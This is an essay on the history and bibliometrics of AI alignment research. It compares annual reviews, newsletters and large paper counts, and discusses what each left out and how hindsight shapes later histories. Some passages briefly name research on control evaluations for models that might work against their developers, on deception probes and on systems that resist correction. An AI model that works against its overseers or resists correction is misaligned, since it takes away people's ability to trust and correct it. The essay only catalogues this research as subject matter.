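One of the main branches in 2023 was "Control the thing", which Leech explained as finding out how to "predictably affect model behaviour". Its 13 full entries included training models on human feedback, reward learning and research on the brain circuits behind human social instincts. Another was Redwood Research's control evaluations, which used "control" in a much narrower sense. The researchers ask whether developers could safely use a model that might be working against them.

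The 2024 edition kept the branch but changed its explanation to finding out how to "predictably detect and quash misbehaviour", which is closer to Redwood's meaning. In 2025 the branch disappeared, and "Control" became the name of one agenda with 22 outputs. The compilers still used the word broadly when they explained black-box safety as work to "understand and control current model behaviour". Mallah had given the word another meaning in the Future of Life Institute's 2017 map, where it covered methods of overseeing, interrupting and correcting a system.

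The fall in entries under "control", from 13 in 2023 to one in 2025, could be mistaken for a collapse in interest. The compilers wrote in 2024 that the field's turn towards control instead of alignment seemed to have continued. The meaning of "control" matters when quoting that remark. In the broad sense used in 2023, control included training a model to want the right things, so a turn from alignment to control would make little sense.

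### What the staff estimates can support

Prosaic alignment has the largest staff estimate in these reviews. In 2024 the compilers renamed it "iterative alignment" because they thought people should recognise and accept the name of their own work. They also noted that the old name misrepresented its origin, since Paul Christiano had written about aligning "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built with roughly existing methods, and not about a prosaic way of aligning it.

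| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic, later iterative, alignment | About 1,000 | 1,000+ | More than 500 "in some sense" |
| Control, in the narrow sense | 10? | 9 | 5–50 |
| Developmental interpretability | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| Reward learning, later assistance games | ? | 10+ | No estimate |
| Mild optimisation | 2? | ? | 10–50 |

In the first row, "more than 500" and "1,000+" are both minimums, so the number of people may not have fallen by half between 2023 and 2025. If 1,200 people had done this work in all three years, the 2024 and 2025 figures would both be correct, and the 2023 figure would be a reasonable guess.

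The entries also cover different work. In 2023 Leech included constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. In 2025 that method belonged under "Model specs and constitutions", a separate entry with no staff estimate, so there is no figure to add back for it. Neighbouring entries have estimates, such as 50–150 people for synthetic data and more than 100 for safeguards, but some of those people may already be counted in the 500.

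The compilers did not explain how they reached any of these totals. The 2024 and 2025 editions both describe the people counted as post-training teams at most of the big AI companies, so a changed definition can't easily explain the difference between them. The compilers may have become more cautious or made a different guess. A real fall would be surprising in an industry that was growing quickly, which is a reason to doubt the comparison but doesn't prove that numbers rose.

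Among the smaller agendas, the estimate for control went from 9 people to 5–50, so the number could have roughly halved or grown fivefold. The first figure covered roughly one organisation, while the second was for an agenda that included Redwood, three large AI companies and a British government institute. The estimate of 10–50 people for mild optimisation seems high, since that agenda had only four outputs.

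Readers also can't add up the estimates within one edition. In 2025 the compilers estimated 30–60 people each for "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability", and listed the same ten names under both. They may have split one entry and copied its details into both halves, in which case their estimate for the two together may be 30–60 people rather than 60–120.

The estimates are most useful for showing large differences within a single year. For 2023, they put about 1,000 people on prosaic alignment and two on Kosoy's theory of learning agents, a gap far too wide for any of these problems to explain.

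### What the output counts can support

The number of outputs listed depends on how hard the compilers searched and how finely they divided a subject. At two hours an entry, they spent roughly 28 hours on the 14 divisions of interpretability. If interpretability had been a single entry, they would have spent two hours on it and almost certainly listed far fewer than 202 outputs. The categories therefore affect the counts that people might use to justify them.

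Splitting a subject also creates more places to list the same work. One post about uses for deception probes (tools for detecting dishonesty from a model's internal activity) appears under three interpretability divisions: extracting hidden knowledge, detecting lies and monitoring concepts. At least eight other works appear in two of the 14 divisions. Removing the repeats leaves at most 192 works, only about 5% fewer, so double counting matters much less than the extra searching.

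The number of outputs per person can't be compared fairly between 2023 and 2025, because Leech named a couple of notable advances in 2023, while the team collected papers systematically in 2025. For prosaic alignment in 2023, Leech listed two outputs and about 1,000 people, or one output for every 500 people. In 2025 the two divisions called iterative alignment have 18 outputs between them. With 500 people, that is one output for every 28, about 18 times the 2023 rate.

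## What the records left out, checked against larger collections

A record doesn't show what its compiler never found. One way to look for missing work is to compare the record with a collection that other people gathered by a different rule, such as every paper at certain conferences. If a paper is in the collection but not in the record, the compiler excluded its subject, thought the paper was poor or missed it. The stated inclusion rule usually shows whether the subject was excluded. For a single paper, we often can't tell the other two reasons apart, because neither Shah nor Larks published a list of rejected papers.

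The two lists also have to be independent, because copying from one to the other makes both look more complete than they are. Suppose a newsletter has 100 papers and a database has 200, with 50 in both. The newsletter has a quarter of the database's papers, and if it covered the rest of the field equally well, the field has about 400 papers. If the database's compilers had also copied in the 50 papers that only the newsletter had, the newsletter would have 40% of the database's papers, and the estimate for the field would fall to 250.

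Nobody seems to have checked Shah, Larks or the shallow reviews paper by paper against a larger collection. But several teams have counted AI safety research for other reasons, and their totals show where the largest gaps are.

### A database built on motivation

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* listed about 930 works on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale. Like Larks, Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare organisations.

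Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it said something substantial about making transformative AI safe and was motivated by that aim. They left out papers that the authors would probably have written anyway. They admitted that judging motives was subjective. But including everything relevant would have let in every paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Requiring authors to mention transformative AI would have penalised those who avoided the subject for the sake of appearances.

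They aimed for near-complete coverage of only about 360 of the works, which were formal papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations concerned with safety. They described their selection of blog posts as haphazard. It included 106 posts from the Alignment Forum, which had more than 2,000 posts by March 2022.

The database shows how filing work by organisation can distort a trend. Technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and a reader of a review arranged like Larks's would mainly have seen this drop. The total number of papers fell only from 92 to 82, because those from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161.

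Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop. Delay was one possible cause, since organisations often learn late about their own researchers' papers, and a bibliography cannot list papers published after it. But delay should also have reduced the number of papers on governance and forecasting, and that number did not fall.

Riedel and Deibel compiled their database partly from Larks's reviews and Shah's newsletter, so finding the same papers in all three is little evidence of how complete any of them is. The database is more useful for finding papers that Shah and Larks missed, because Riedel and Deibel also asked the organisations for lists of their work, and almost all replied.

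### The Kirchner study

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered a much larger collection, with more than 53 million words.

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| LessWrong posts | 28,259 |
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Posts from blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers on alignment | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
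| Summaries from Shah's newsletter | 420 |
| Papers and reports not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

(The study's own table has 28,252 LessWrong posts, seven fewer than its text.)

The team used the LessWrong posts as a baseline and did not count them as alignment research. The 420 summaries are probably fewer than half of those in the newsletter. Its first, 94th and last issues have six to eight summaries each, and at that rate all 173 issues would have more than 1,000.

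#### How the team sorted the articles

The main analysis covers only the Alignment Forum posts and the arXiv papers. A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects got similar numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first few paragraphs instead.

They then sorted the articles with k-means, which starts with a chosen number of central points. It assigns each article to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The team chose five groups and named them once they had seen who had written the most in each.

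| Cluster | Articles | Most prolific researcher | Mostly published on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong, 154 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong, 54 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models) | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt, 20 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | Sergey Levine, 55 | arXiv |
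| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo, 21 | Alignment Forum |

The cluster sizes are approximate, since they add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the first table lists for the two sources. The team acknowledged that its choice of the number of clusters was partly subjective, and that articles with similar wording may use quite different methods.

Alignment foundations, the largest cluster, is also the subject Shah most openly neglected. The comparison here is a fair test of the newsletter, because the team took every Forum post except event notices, whether or not Shah had mentioned it. About 31% of the articles are in the cluster, but that overstates the amount of work, because five people wrote up to 444 of the 988 articles and many posts are much shorter than a paper.

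#### Why the arXiv papers are not an independent check

For arXiv papers, Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's database. They added papers from Larks's 2021 review, a reading list by Victoria Krakovna and Shah's newsletter, and some they found themselves. A paper that Larks reviewed in 2019 could therefore have passed into the database and then into the Kirchner collection, and a historian might mistake its appearance in all three for three independent finds.

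#### Growth, and a gap that the team inherited

The study found that most of the growth between 2012 and 2022 came after 2017. Fewer than 20 articles appeared on either platform in 2017, but by 2022 the figure was over 400 a year. The Alignment Forum opened only in 2018, so part of the increase may be writing that would previously have gone elsewhere.

The number of arXiv papers, however, fell sharply after 2019. The team suspected that they had missed recent work, so they trained a program to tell their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers cited in them. Given one paper of each kind, the program would rate the alignment paper higher about three times out of four. They ran it on arXiv's main AI section and added the 4,621 papers with high scores. With these included, the number of arXiv papers no longer fell and grew as fast as the number of Forum posts.

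This suggests that the drop Riedel and Deibel had seen in 2020 was at least partly due to papers that nobody had found yet. It is weaker evidence of how many papers were missing, because a program with that accuracy makes many mistakes. The program was also trained on alignment papers that Larks, Shah and others had already picked out, so it would be less likely to detect a kind of research that all of them had overlooked.

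### Why one count is 383 and another is 45,000

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". This produced 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following references from 11 influential works, then read through the papers and kept 383, removing those that were not mainly about AI, did not clearly give the need for safe AI as a reason for the work, or applied only to one narrow use.

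The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research, according to its *Still a drop in the bucket*. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with as few harmful side effects as possible. This includes work on bias and explainability but excludes research agendas and most policy papers. Analysts at CSET labelled example articles, which ETO used to develop rules of thumb, such as keywords, for labelling many more. ETO then trained a program on those labels and ran it on a huge collection of English-language articles.

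ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022. The two periods overlap by five years, so the extra 15,000 articles are not one year's growth.

Three other studies compared safety research with AI ethics, which deals mainly with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 conference papers. They kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, then had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had language models classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, without keywords. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took all papers from two ethics conferences. For safety, they added 1,397 papers from laboratories and individual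 researchers to their earlier 383.

| Count | Period | Where the team looked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Mainly 2016–2020 | 17 organisations and earlier bibliographies | About 930 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | To March 2022 | Alignment Forum and arXiv | 2,845 before the program's additions |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | To November 2023 | Academic indexes | 383 |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | English-language articles of all kinds | About 45,000 |
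| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | To July 2025 | Two ethics conferences; safety laboratories and researchers | 1,780 safety, 1,770 ethics |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | 12 conferences | 2,874 safety, 2,959 ethics, 609 mixed |
| Silva | 2020–2025 | 10 conferences | 2,182 safety, 4,226 ethics |

ETO's total is more than 100 times the smallest one, mostly because ETO uses a broader definition and a larger collection. ETO could count a paper on why a bank's program rejects certain loan applicants. Riedel and Deibel would exclude it because its authors were not thinking about transformative AI.

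How safety papers are defined affects the count even when two teams study nearly the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller found about as many safety papers as ethics papers, while Silva found almost twice as many on ethics. Roytburg and Miller treated robustness and explainability as safety keywords. Silva put general work on these subjects in a separate class and left it out of both totals. A claim that one field is larger than the other therefore means little without the rule used to classify papers. The almost equal totals in the 2026 study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't show which field is larger, since they depend on which conferences and laboratories the two researchers chose.

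The large collections also have gaps. Silva found only two papers in six years whose main subject was control in Redwood Research's narrow sense, while the 2025 shallow review lists 22 outputs on control for one year. Conference papers take months to appear, and much of the work on control came out as blog posts or company reports. For a new subject, a shallow review can be far more complete than a search of conference papers.

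### The paper that never used the word "mesa"

A person can notice a connection that a keyword search would miss. In 2021 Larks linked the imitation learning paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues to mesa-optimisers (learned systems with goals of their own), a term the authors had used only in a forum post. Larks tagged the paper IRL (inverse reinforcement learning), so the tag would not lead a historian to the connection.

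A longer list of keywords reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The safety terms that Roytburg and Miller printed include "reward hacking" and "power-seeking", but not "mesa". Their keywords found 68 of 75 test papers known to be about safety. That result probably overstates how well the keywords work, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The safety terms also matched 31 of 75 unrelated papers, so the team added a language model to filter out irrelevant ones. The model could not recover papers that the keywords had missed.

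Replacing keywords with a language model would not have solved the problem. Silva's models received only titles and abstracts, and the explanation was in a forum post. Somebody had to read two documents published in different places and realise that they were about the same work.

This is only one paper, and people miss things that a simple rule would catch. Larks overlooked infra-Bayesianism, a theory whose main texts were on the Alignment Forum. Kirchner's team collected everything on the forum, so they didn't have to notice the theory to include it.

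### Where the records share a blind spot

#### Unpublished work

Leech excluded secret research on purpose, and Larks had no access to most of the private documents in which researchers exchanged ideas. Larger collections do not help much, because their compilers cannot see this work either. ETO says that its figures omit non-public research. Apart from blog posts, the only MIRI papers from 2020 in Riedel and Deibel's database had been available as preprints for several years. Judged by that count alone, MIRI did almost nothing new in 2020, although it was winding down a large secret programme at the time.

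Talks are easier to recover. Kirchner's team collected 494 transcripts, most of them from two YouTube playlists, and paid people to correct the machine-generated ones. These transcripts are a good place to look for ideas that researchers discussed in public but never wrote up.

The shallow reviews cover publicly available informal writing better than most academic counts do. In 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because the posts usually lack useful metadata, such as a standard abstract. The decision had nothing to do with the posts' quality.

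#### Academic work under other names

Leech knew that many academics did relevant research without calling it alignment, and chose not to look for it. Riedel and Deibel gave the best reason for such a limit. So many papers are merely relevant to safety that two people could not maintain a bibliography of them all.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued in 2025 against defining the field by its concern with human extinction. They thought this could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what safety research involves, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures. Their largest group of papers deals with noisy or unusual data, an old problem in engineering, and their smallest with undesirable behaviour, including systems that resist correction. These proportions depend partly on the search terms, since "robust" is a standard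 word in papers about noisy data.

By Larks's or Leech's rules, most of those papers did not belong in the reviews. Papers on making language models follow human intentions did belong, even if their authors had never heard of LessWrong, and there is good evidence that the shallow reviews missed many of them. Silva counted 1,282 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2025, using a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems. The 2024 and 2025 shallow reviews together have about 1,000 links. Even if every link led to a different paper in Silva's count, about 280 papers would be missing from both reviews. The real number must be much higher, because the reviews also list blog posts, company reports and work never presented at a conference.

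Silva's count has errors too. A second language model disagreed with some of the first model's labels, and one of the study's authors checked 131 of the disputed labels and agreed with the first model on 96. But these errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

#### Work in Chinese

None of the compilers gave a reason for leaving out research in Chinese. It was probably an oversight, since they read English-language forums, searched for English words and asked people they knew. The 2025 shallow review has a paragraph on Chinese companies and mentions that academic safety research in China is growing, but it lists no outputs there.

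Many of the larger counts also leave out work that is not in English. ETO found that 12% of safety articles had an author at a Chinese institution, compared with 30% for American institutions, but it did not count articles published only in Chinese. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review that coded 85 papers in full, dropped 13 others because they were not available in English.

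CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022) is a better starting point. It used a large Chinese database of academic papers along with several Western ones. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it identified eight groups of safety research with just over 15,000 papers, and found substantial growth in Chinese work on robustness. But it covers only robustness, interpretability and reward learning. None of these studies estimates how many safety papers exist only in Chinese.

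#### Ethics and fairness

Larks deliberately left out most research on bias, considering the concern largely political. The shallow reviews cover large unintended effects of future systems, a scope that also excludes most bias research. Silva objects that under this kind of boundary, some people's suffering counts as a catastrophe and other people's only as bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study, eight mention race and none names Black communities.

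These figures partly result from Silva's definitions, which put most research on social bias under ethics. Silva acknowledges this, and also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their category, and found that only three describe racial harm in terms of safety.

Some of the 254 papers should interest even a reader who shares Larks's priorities, because they report that toxic-language filters, attempts to make models less toxic, and alignment training can harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety methods, but the researchers presented and published the work as ethics. A compiler who excludes ethics will therefore miss evidence about how well alignment methods work, probably without meaning to.

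Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, so someone who relies on colleagues to hear about new work, as Leech did in 2023, will not often hear about ethics papers. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers in the study had used keywords from both fields.

#### Governance

Governance is the clearest example of a topic left out on purpose. Larks covered it until 2021, but Leech left it out because it attracted attention anyway, and the later shallow reviews did the same. No yearly record has covered it since.

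The larger collections are a poor guide to policy research. ETO excludes most of it because it usually aims to change the incentives of companies and governments, not to explain how to make a system safe. Silva found only 27 safety papers on policy, strategy or forecasting, and another 183 on governance and law among the ethics papers. Many policy researchers publish reports through their own institutions and never submit them to machine learning conferences.

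The Kirchner collection and Riedel and Deibel's database both include governance, but the first ends in early 2022 and the second in 2020. For later years, a historian would do better to start with the publication lists of institutions such as GovAI and CSET.

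## How running records differ from later histories

A historian can partly fill the gaps in one record by consulting another. But the compilers did not yet know what would come of the work, and consulting more records cannot make up for that. Later writers do know, which tempts them to describe the past as tidier than it was.

### What a perfect chronicler could not write

The philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything the moment it happens, even what other people are thinking, and writes it down immediately. In 1618, the chronicler could have recorded every detail of the Defenestration of Prague, in which Protestant rebels threw three men out of a castle window. But the chronicler could not have written that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last.

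Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a description of an event that refers to later events. An example from alignment is "In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method that companies later used to train chatbots." An ideal chronicler who had the paper, every conversation behind it and every author's private hopes for it still could not have written that sentence in 2017.

A recent reassessment, *What did Danto show?*, gives two reasons why the importance of an event may be unknowable at the time. Sometimes the outcome is still open, as in Prague. In other cases the evidence exists but people lack the concept needed to recognise it. In 1831, Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and did not notice the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left, though he later wrote that they were plain evidence of one.

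Larks filed TruthfulQA under "Other" because the review had no category for evals. A historian who now has that category can go back to the review and pick out the early evals. But they can't learn from a 2017 record what later became of the 2017 paper.

Danto thought he had found something special about historical knowledge, and many philosophers of history agree. *What did Danto show?* disputes this, pointing out that biologists also need hindsight. When a population splits in two, nobody can tell for many generations whether a new species has begun to form. The paper also argues that the practical consequences are small, since everyone already knows that an explanation has to wait for the outcome. That may be true for working scientists, but someone judging an old review can still use the reminder not to blame the compiler for missing what nobody could have known.

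### Annals, chronicles and endings

Hayden White, a theorist of history, compared three ways of writing about the past. Annals list events by date without connecting them. A chronicle comes closer to telling a story but breaks off without a conclusion. A historical narrative has a plot and an ending, which give the events a moral meaning. White argued that real events lack this completeness, and that people value narrative because they wish events had it.

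The contents page of the *Alignment Newsletter* looks like annals at first, because the titles of the first 53 issues give only a number and sometimes a date. From issue 54, on how to keep a confined AI system unambitious, Shah put a subject in almost every title, so the list shows what he thought most important each week. Like one of White's chronicles, it then breaks off, at issue 173, on recent language models from DeepMind.

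Shah gave no reason for ending his newsletter, whose last issue was about language models. A historian could easily write a neat ending in which these models transformed the field in 2022 and made his broad survey of it obsolete, but the only evidence for that story is the order of events.

White did not think narrative was better than the other two forms, and he doubted its claim to objectivity. Other theorists value it more. *Knowledge and Narrative*, a book on historical theory, treats narrative as a way of knowing about the past and gives special attention to the kind of sentence Danto described. Both positions are compatible with a modest rule: historians who add a cause or an ending to what the alignment records show should say what supports it, even if the only support is that the story runs more smoothly.

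### History as progress towards the present

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Butterfield criticised historians for siding with Protestants and Whigs (an English party associated with the power of Parliament), praising successful revolutions and telling a story that ratified or even glorified the present. According to the American Historical Association, his main targets were grand accounts of the growth of personal liberty and parliamentary authority.

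Historians now use "whig history" for any account that divides people in the past into those who helped to bring about the present and those who stood in the way. Butterfield thought a historian should instead "destroy those very analogies which we imagined to exist" between the past and our own time. His example was Magna Carta, which later generations took for an early statement of their own liberties. Historians who read it in its original setting found a feudal document with different implications.

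Records from 2016 show that Larks gave to MIRI partly on the grounds that hardly anyone else would have done its mathematical work. A later whig history of alignment might treat mathematical theories of agents, known as agent foundations, mainly as a false start that people gave up as the field progressed towards experiments on real language models. Larks may have been wrong, but a historian who leaves out Larks's argument cannot explain why sensible donors paid for the research.

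Butterfield found his own advice hard to follow. Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, points out that in his 1949 history of modern science, Butterfield declared that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything" that had happened for centuries. The historian Rupert Hall later argued that nobody can keep to Butterfield's rules in the history of science, because some present-minded judgement is unavoidable. Historians of alignment have the same difficulty, because they have to know something about present-day methods to recognise which old papers are related to them.

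### Running records also tell stories

Running records reflect their compilers' judgements too. Larks ended every review with a donation, which is both a conclusion and a moral judgement. Leech supplied a theory of change for researchers who had never stated one. Shah chose articles partly because they agreed with his own understanding of alignment.

Compilers also wrote some history. Issue 59 of the newsletter is titled "How arguments for AI risk have changed over time", issue 84 is about a review of alignment work in 2018 and 2019, and issue 120 is about the intellectual roots of AI and alignment.

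Larks's reviews show that hindsight can enter a running record within a year. In 2016, Larks noted that MIRI's lead researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was advising and partly owned a start-up that wanted to explain mathematics more intuitively, and that MIRI had paid him to write for its platform. That passage contains no forecast. A year later the start-up, Arbital, seemed to have failed, and Larks wrote of having been unhappy about the arrangement in 2016, partly because Larks had expected Arbital to fail.

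Larks may well have expected this and not published it, but the 2017 review is only evidence of what Larks remembered thinking in 2016. The same review contains a smaller change of this kind. In 2016, Larks wrote that MIRI's move towards machine learning was "possibly a mistake". In 2017, Larks recalled having thought it a mistake, without the "possibly", and added that MIRI had changed direction less than expected.

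Running records and later histories differ partly in degree. A sentence's value as a record depends on how long after the event the author wrote it and what had happened in the meantime. A historian who wants to know what Larks thought of MIRI in 2016 should quote the 2016 edition, even though the 2017 edition explains that opinion more clearly.

### How review articles change what people cite

A review describes a field, but it may also change which papers people in the field later use. The best evidence is *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021), a study of about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals from 1990 to 2016.

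They counted an article as a review only if it appeared in one of the *Annual Reviews* journals, whose editors invite experts to summarise a subject. They treated the many reviews published elsewhere as ordinary papers, which probably makes the measured effect too small. About 9% of the articles had at least one citation from an *Annual Reviews* article.

Experts tend to review papers that are already attracting attention, and interest in almost any paper eventually fades, so simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed papers would be misleading. McMahan and McFarland therefore modelled how citations to each paper rise and fall with age, allowing for its journal, subject, length and number of references. They also estimated how often each paper could have been reviewed but was not. They then checked whether citations departed from the expected pattern after a review cited the paper, leaving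 out citations from the reviews themselves.

After its first review, a typical paper received about 11% fewer citations each year than the model would otherwise predict. After its third, it received about 30% fewer. A paper that would have received 20 citations a year would receive about 18 after one review and 14 after three.

These figures are for a baseline paper in the model. When the two researchers accounted for the characteristics of the papers that reviewers had actually cited, the median loss was nearly 40% for each review, or a fall from 20 citations to about 12. But around 30% of reviewed papers could expect at least a small gain, and about one in eight of those could expect their citations to more than double.

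#### Which papers gain

To find out where the attention went, McMahan and McFarland studied co-citation, in which a later paper cites two earlier ones together. For each review, they drew a network of the papers it cited and compared the seven years before the review's publication with the seven years after. They matched about 6,500 reviews with articles elsewhere that cited similar groups of papers.

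Before a review, the papers tended to form small clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards the clusters weakened and more of the links ran through a few central papers, so the review had in effect given the subject a short reading list. The papers most likely to become central were already prominent and connected clusters that otherwise had little to do with each other.

Most of these structural effects were small. Clustering fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with articles in general, but by only 0.07 compared with the matched articles, so about two-thirds of the apparent change may have been due to the kind of subject that gets a review. Even a paper in an ideal position gained only a little over a tenth of a standard deviation in centrality.

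McMahan argued more broadly on the LSE Impact Blog that reviews shape new subfields from their authors' point of view and could reinforce existing barriers of gender or race. But he found it hard to imagine how anyone could make sense of a growing body of research without reviews.

#### Whether this applies to forum reviews

The percentages do not apply to Shah's newsletter or Larks's reviews. An academic can cite an *Annual Reviews* article in place of ten original papers, but is much less likely to cite an email newsletter that way. The study also covers journals, while most alignment research appeared as preprints, conference papers and forum posts. The shallow reviews are an even poorer match, because most of their entries are lists of links with no account of how the papers relate. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt and colleagues, is closest to the kind of article in the study.

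As Shah's summaries grew longer, the newsletter gained readers but hardly any more clicks on the originals. This looks like the same substitution, but in what people read rather than what they cite. Without a comparison group, though, the figures can't show that a summary reduced any paper's readership.

A better test would take the many papers that Shah listed only by title in the early issues and compare their later citations with those of similar papers he summarised in the same issues. Shah tended to summarise what interested him, so the test would need an adjustment like McMahan and McFarland's for the kind of paper that reviewers choose.

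### LessWrong's Review, a year later

Some judgements are made later than those in a running record but earlier than those in a history. Starting with posts from 2018, LessWrong has held an annual vote on which posts were most valuable, at least about a year after they were published. By then, readers have had time to find out whether they still use an idea, but usually not to see what it finally leads to.

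The Review has three stages. Users nominate posts for two weeks, and each post needs two preliminary votes to continue. For the next four weeks, they write reviews and argue about them. In the last two weeks, they vote on posts with at least one written review.

The final vote is quadratic. Each voter has a fixed number of points, and in the standard version of this method, casting n votes for one item uses n² points. Three votes for one post therefore use nine points, as many as single votes for nine posts. Voters can show that they care strongly about one post, but they have to give up a lot of influence over other posts to do so.

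*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* show how few posts survive the process:

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| With at least one review and a positive score for it | 209 | 196 |
| Kept in the "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 50 |
| Share kept | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

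The site always keeps 50 posts, so the higher share for 2024 does not mean that year's posts were better. The posts also cover all of LessWrong's subjects, and many have nothing to do with alignment.

The written reviews may be more useful to a historian than the ranking. They are dated statements about how a post looked a year or more later, sometimes by its own author. In *2018 Review*, Pace wrote that several of the reviews had substantially changed his mind. A difference between the reviews and the comments from the week of publication is good evidence that opinion shifted among the site's active users, although the two may come from different people.

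Few people took part, at least at first. Only 59 of 430 eligible voters voted on the posts from 2018, and 39 people wrote the 120 reviews. Under *Are we full of bullshit?*, a post introducing a later Review, one user worried that only very active readers would know enough posts to spend all their points, and would therefore have more influence. Another asked why a post without a single review was in the final vote, which suggests that the organisers did not apply their rules strictly. The organisers argue every year about whether the Review is worth the time, and always decide that it is.

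The Review is also a poor guide to how people valued the running records. LessWrong's staff turned the early results into books, mostly going down the ranking until they ran out of room. They left out some posts that did not suit the format. One organiser gave Larks's annual review as an example, saying it was always extremely long and not very relevant three years later. This was reasonable for a book of lasting ideas, but a historian who relied on these books would miss one of the period's best sources.

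### The paper that later accounts made famous

Later accounts often treat *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, as an origin of how companies train chatbots. In the paper's method, a person repeatedly watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and chooses the better one. A program learns from these choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the system.

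In the review for 2017, published that December, Larks called the paper "possibly my favourite paper of the year" and said the system had performed significantly better than expected. Larks was also pleased that OpenAI and DeepMind had worked together.

Larks's reasons differed from those a historian would give today. Larks was interested in bootstrapping, Christiano's idea that people could train one AI system, which would then train another. The three-sentence entry appears among work by organisations Larks was not evaluating and does not mention language or conversation. Larks's large donations that year went to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and a much smaller one went to AI Impacts.

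Other sources from 2017 agree about what the method was for. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, presented it as a step towards safe AI because people would no longer have to write down a goal and risk getting it slightly wrong. A Cambridge seminar that November was about teaching a system to do a backflip or play a game in which rewards are rare. The seminar notice, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Yung, 2017), observed that researchers had used the method only for physical behaviour but that one could imagine it learning moral values too. That suggestion is closer to the method's later use than anything Larks wrote.

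A history that starts with the June paper leaves out the thinking behind it, because the idea was not entirely new in 2017 either. Mallah's map of the field, finished on 2 January, already had an entry called "Human Judgement Learner" near those on informed oversight and on understanding human commands.

Shah's newsletter shows that the method's future was still unclear a year later. In late 2018, it highlighted a paper by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who combined human preferences with expert demonstrations to train a system to play Atari games. The summary described preferences as one of several kinds of feedback, along with demonstrations, rankings and instructions in ordinary language.

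The records therefore show that Larks, at least, recognised the paper's importance, but that alignment researchers did not see chatbots coming. This one success does not show that Larks had unusual foresight. One of the papers Larks had most admired the year before, MIRI's on logical induction, has had no comparable influence on how companies build AI.

### A household robot and the memory of 2019

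Around 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in a LessWrong comment that people were misremembering what alignment researchers used to believe. His main example was *Learning Preferences by Looking at the World*, a 2019 blog post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, which he considered representative of its time.

The two authors imagined a robot that does household chores. Its designers reward it for cleaning but forget to specify everything it should leave unchanged, so it has no reason to avoid breaking things. The authors wrote that this would be a problem even if the robot worked reliably in unfamiliar conditions.

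Barnett then imagined a robot built before 2030 that cleans well, breaks no vases, respects ordinary moral rules and lets people switch it off. By the standard of the 2019 post, he argued, researchers would have solved a substantial part of the problem. But he expected many people on LessWrong to reply that they had never thought this was the hard part. He asked why, in that case, hardly anyone had said so at the time, and why so many researchers had written posts about it. He acknowledged that alignment might still be hard for other reasons, and that a few people had disagreed back then.

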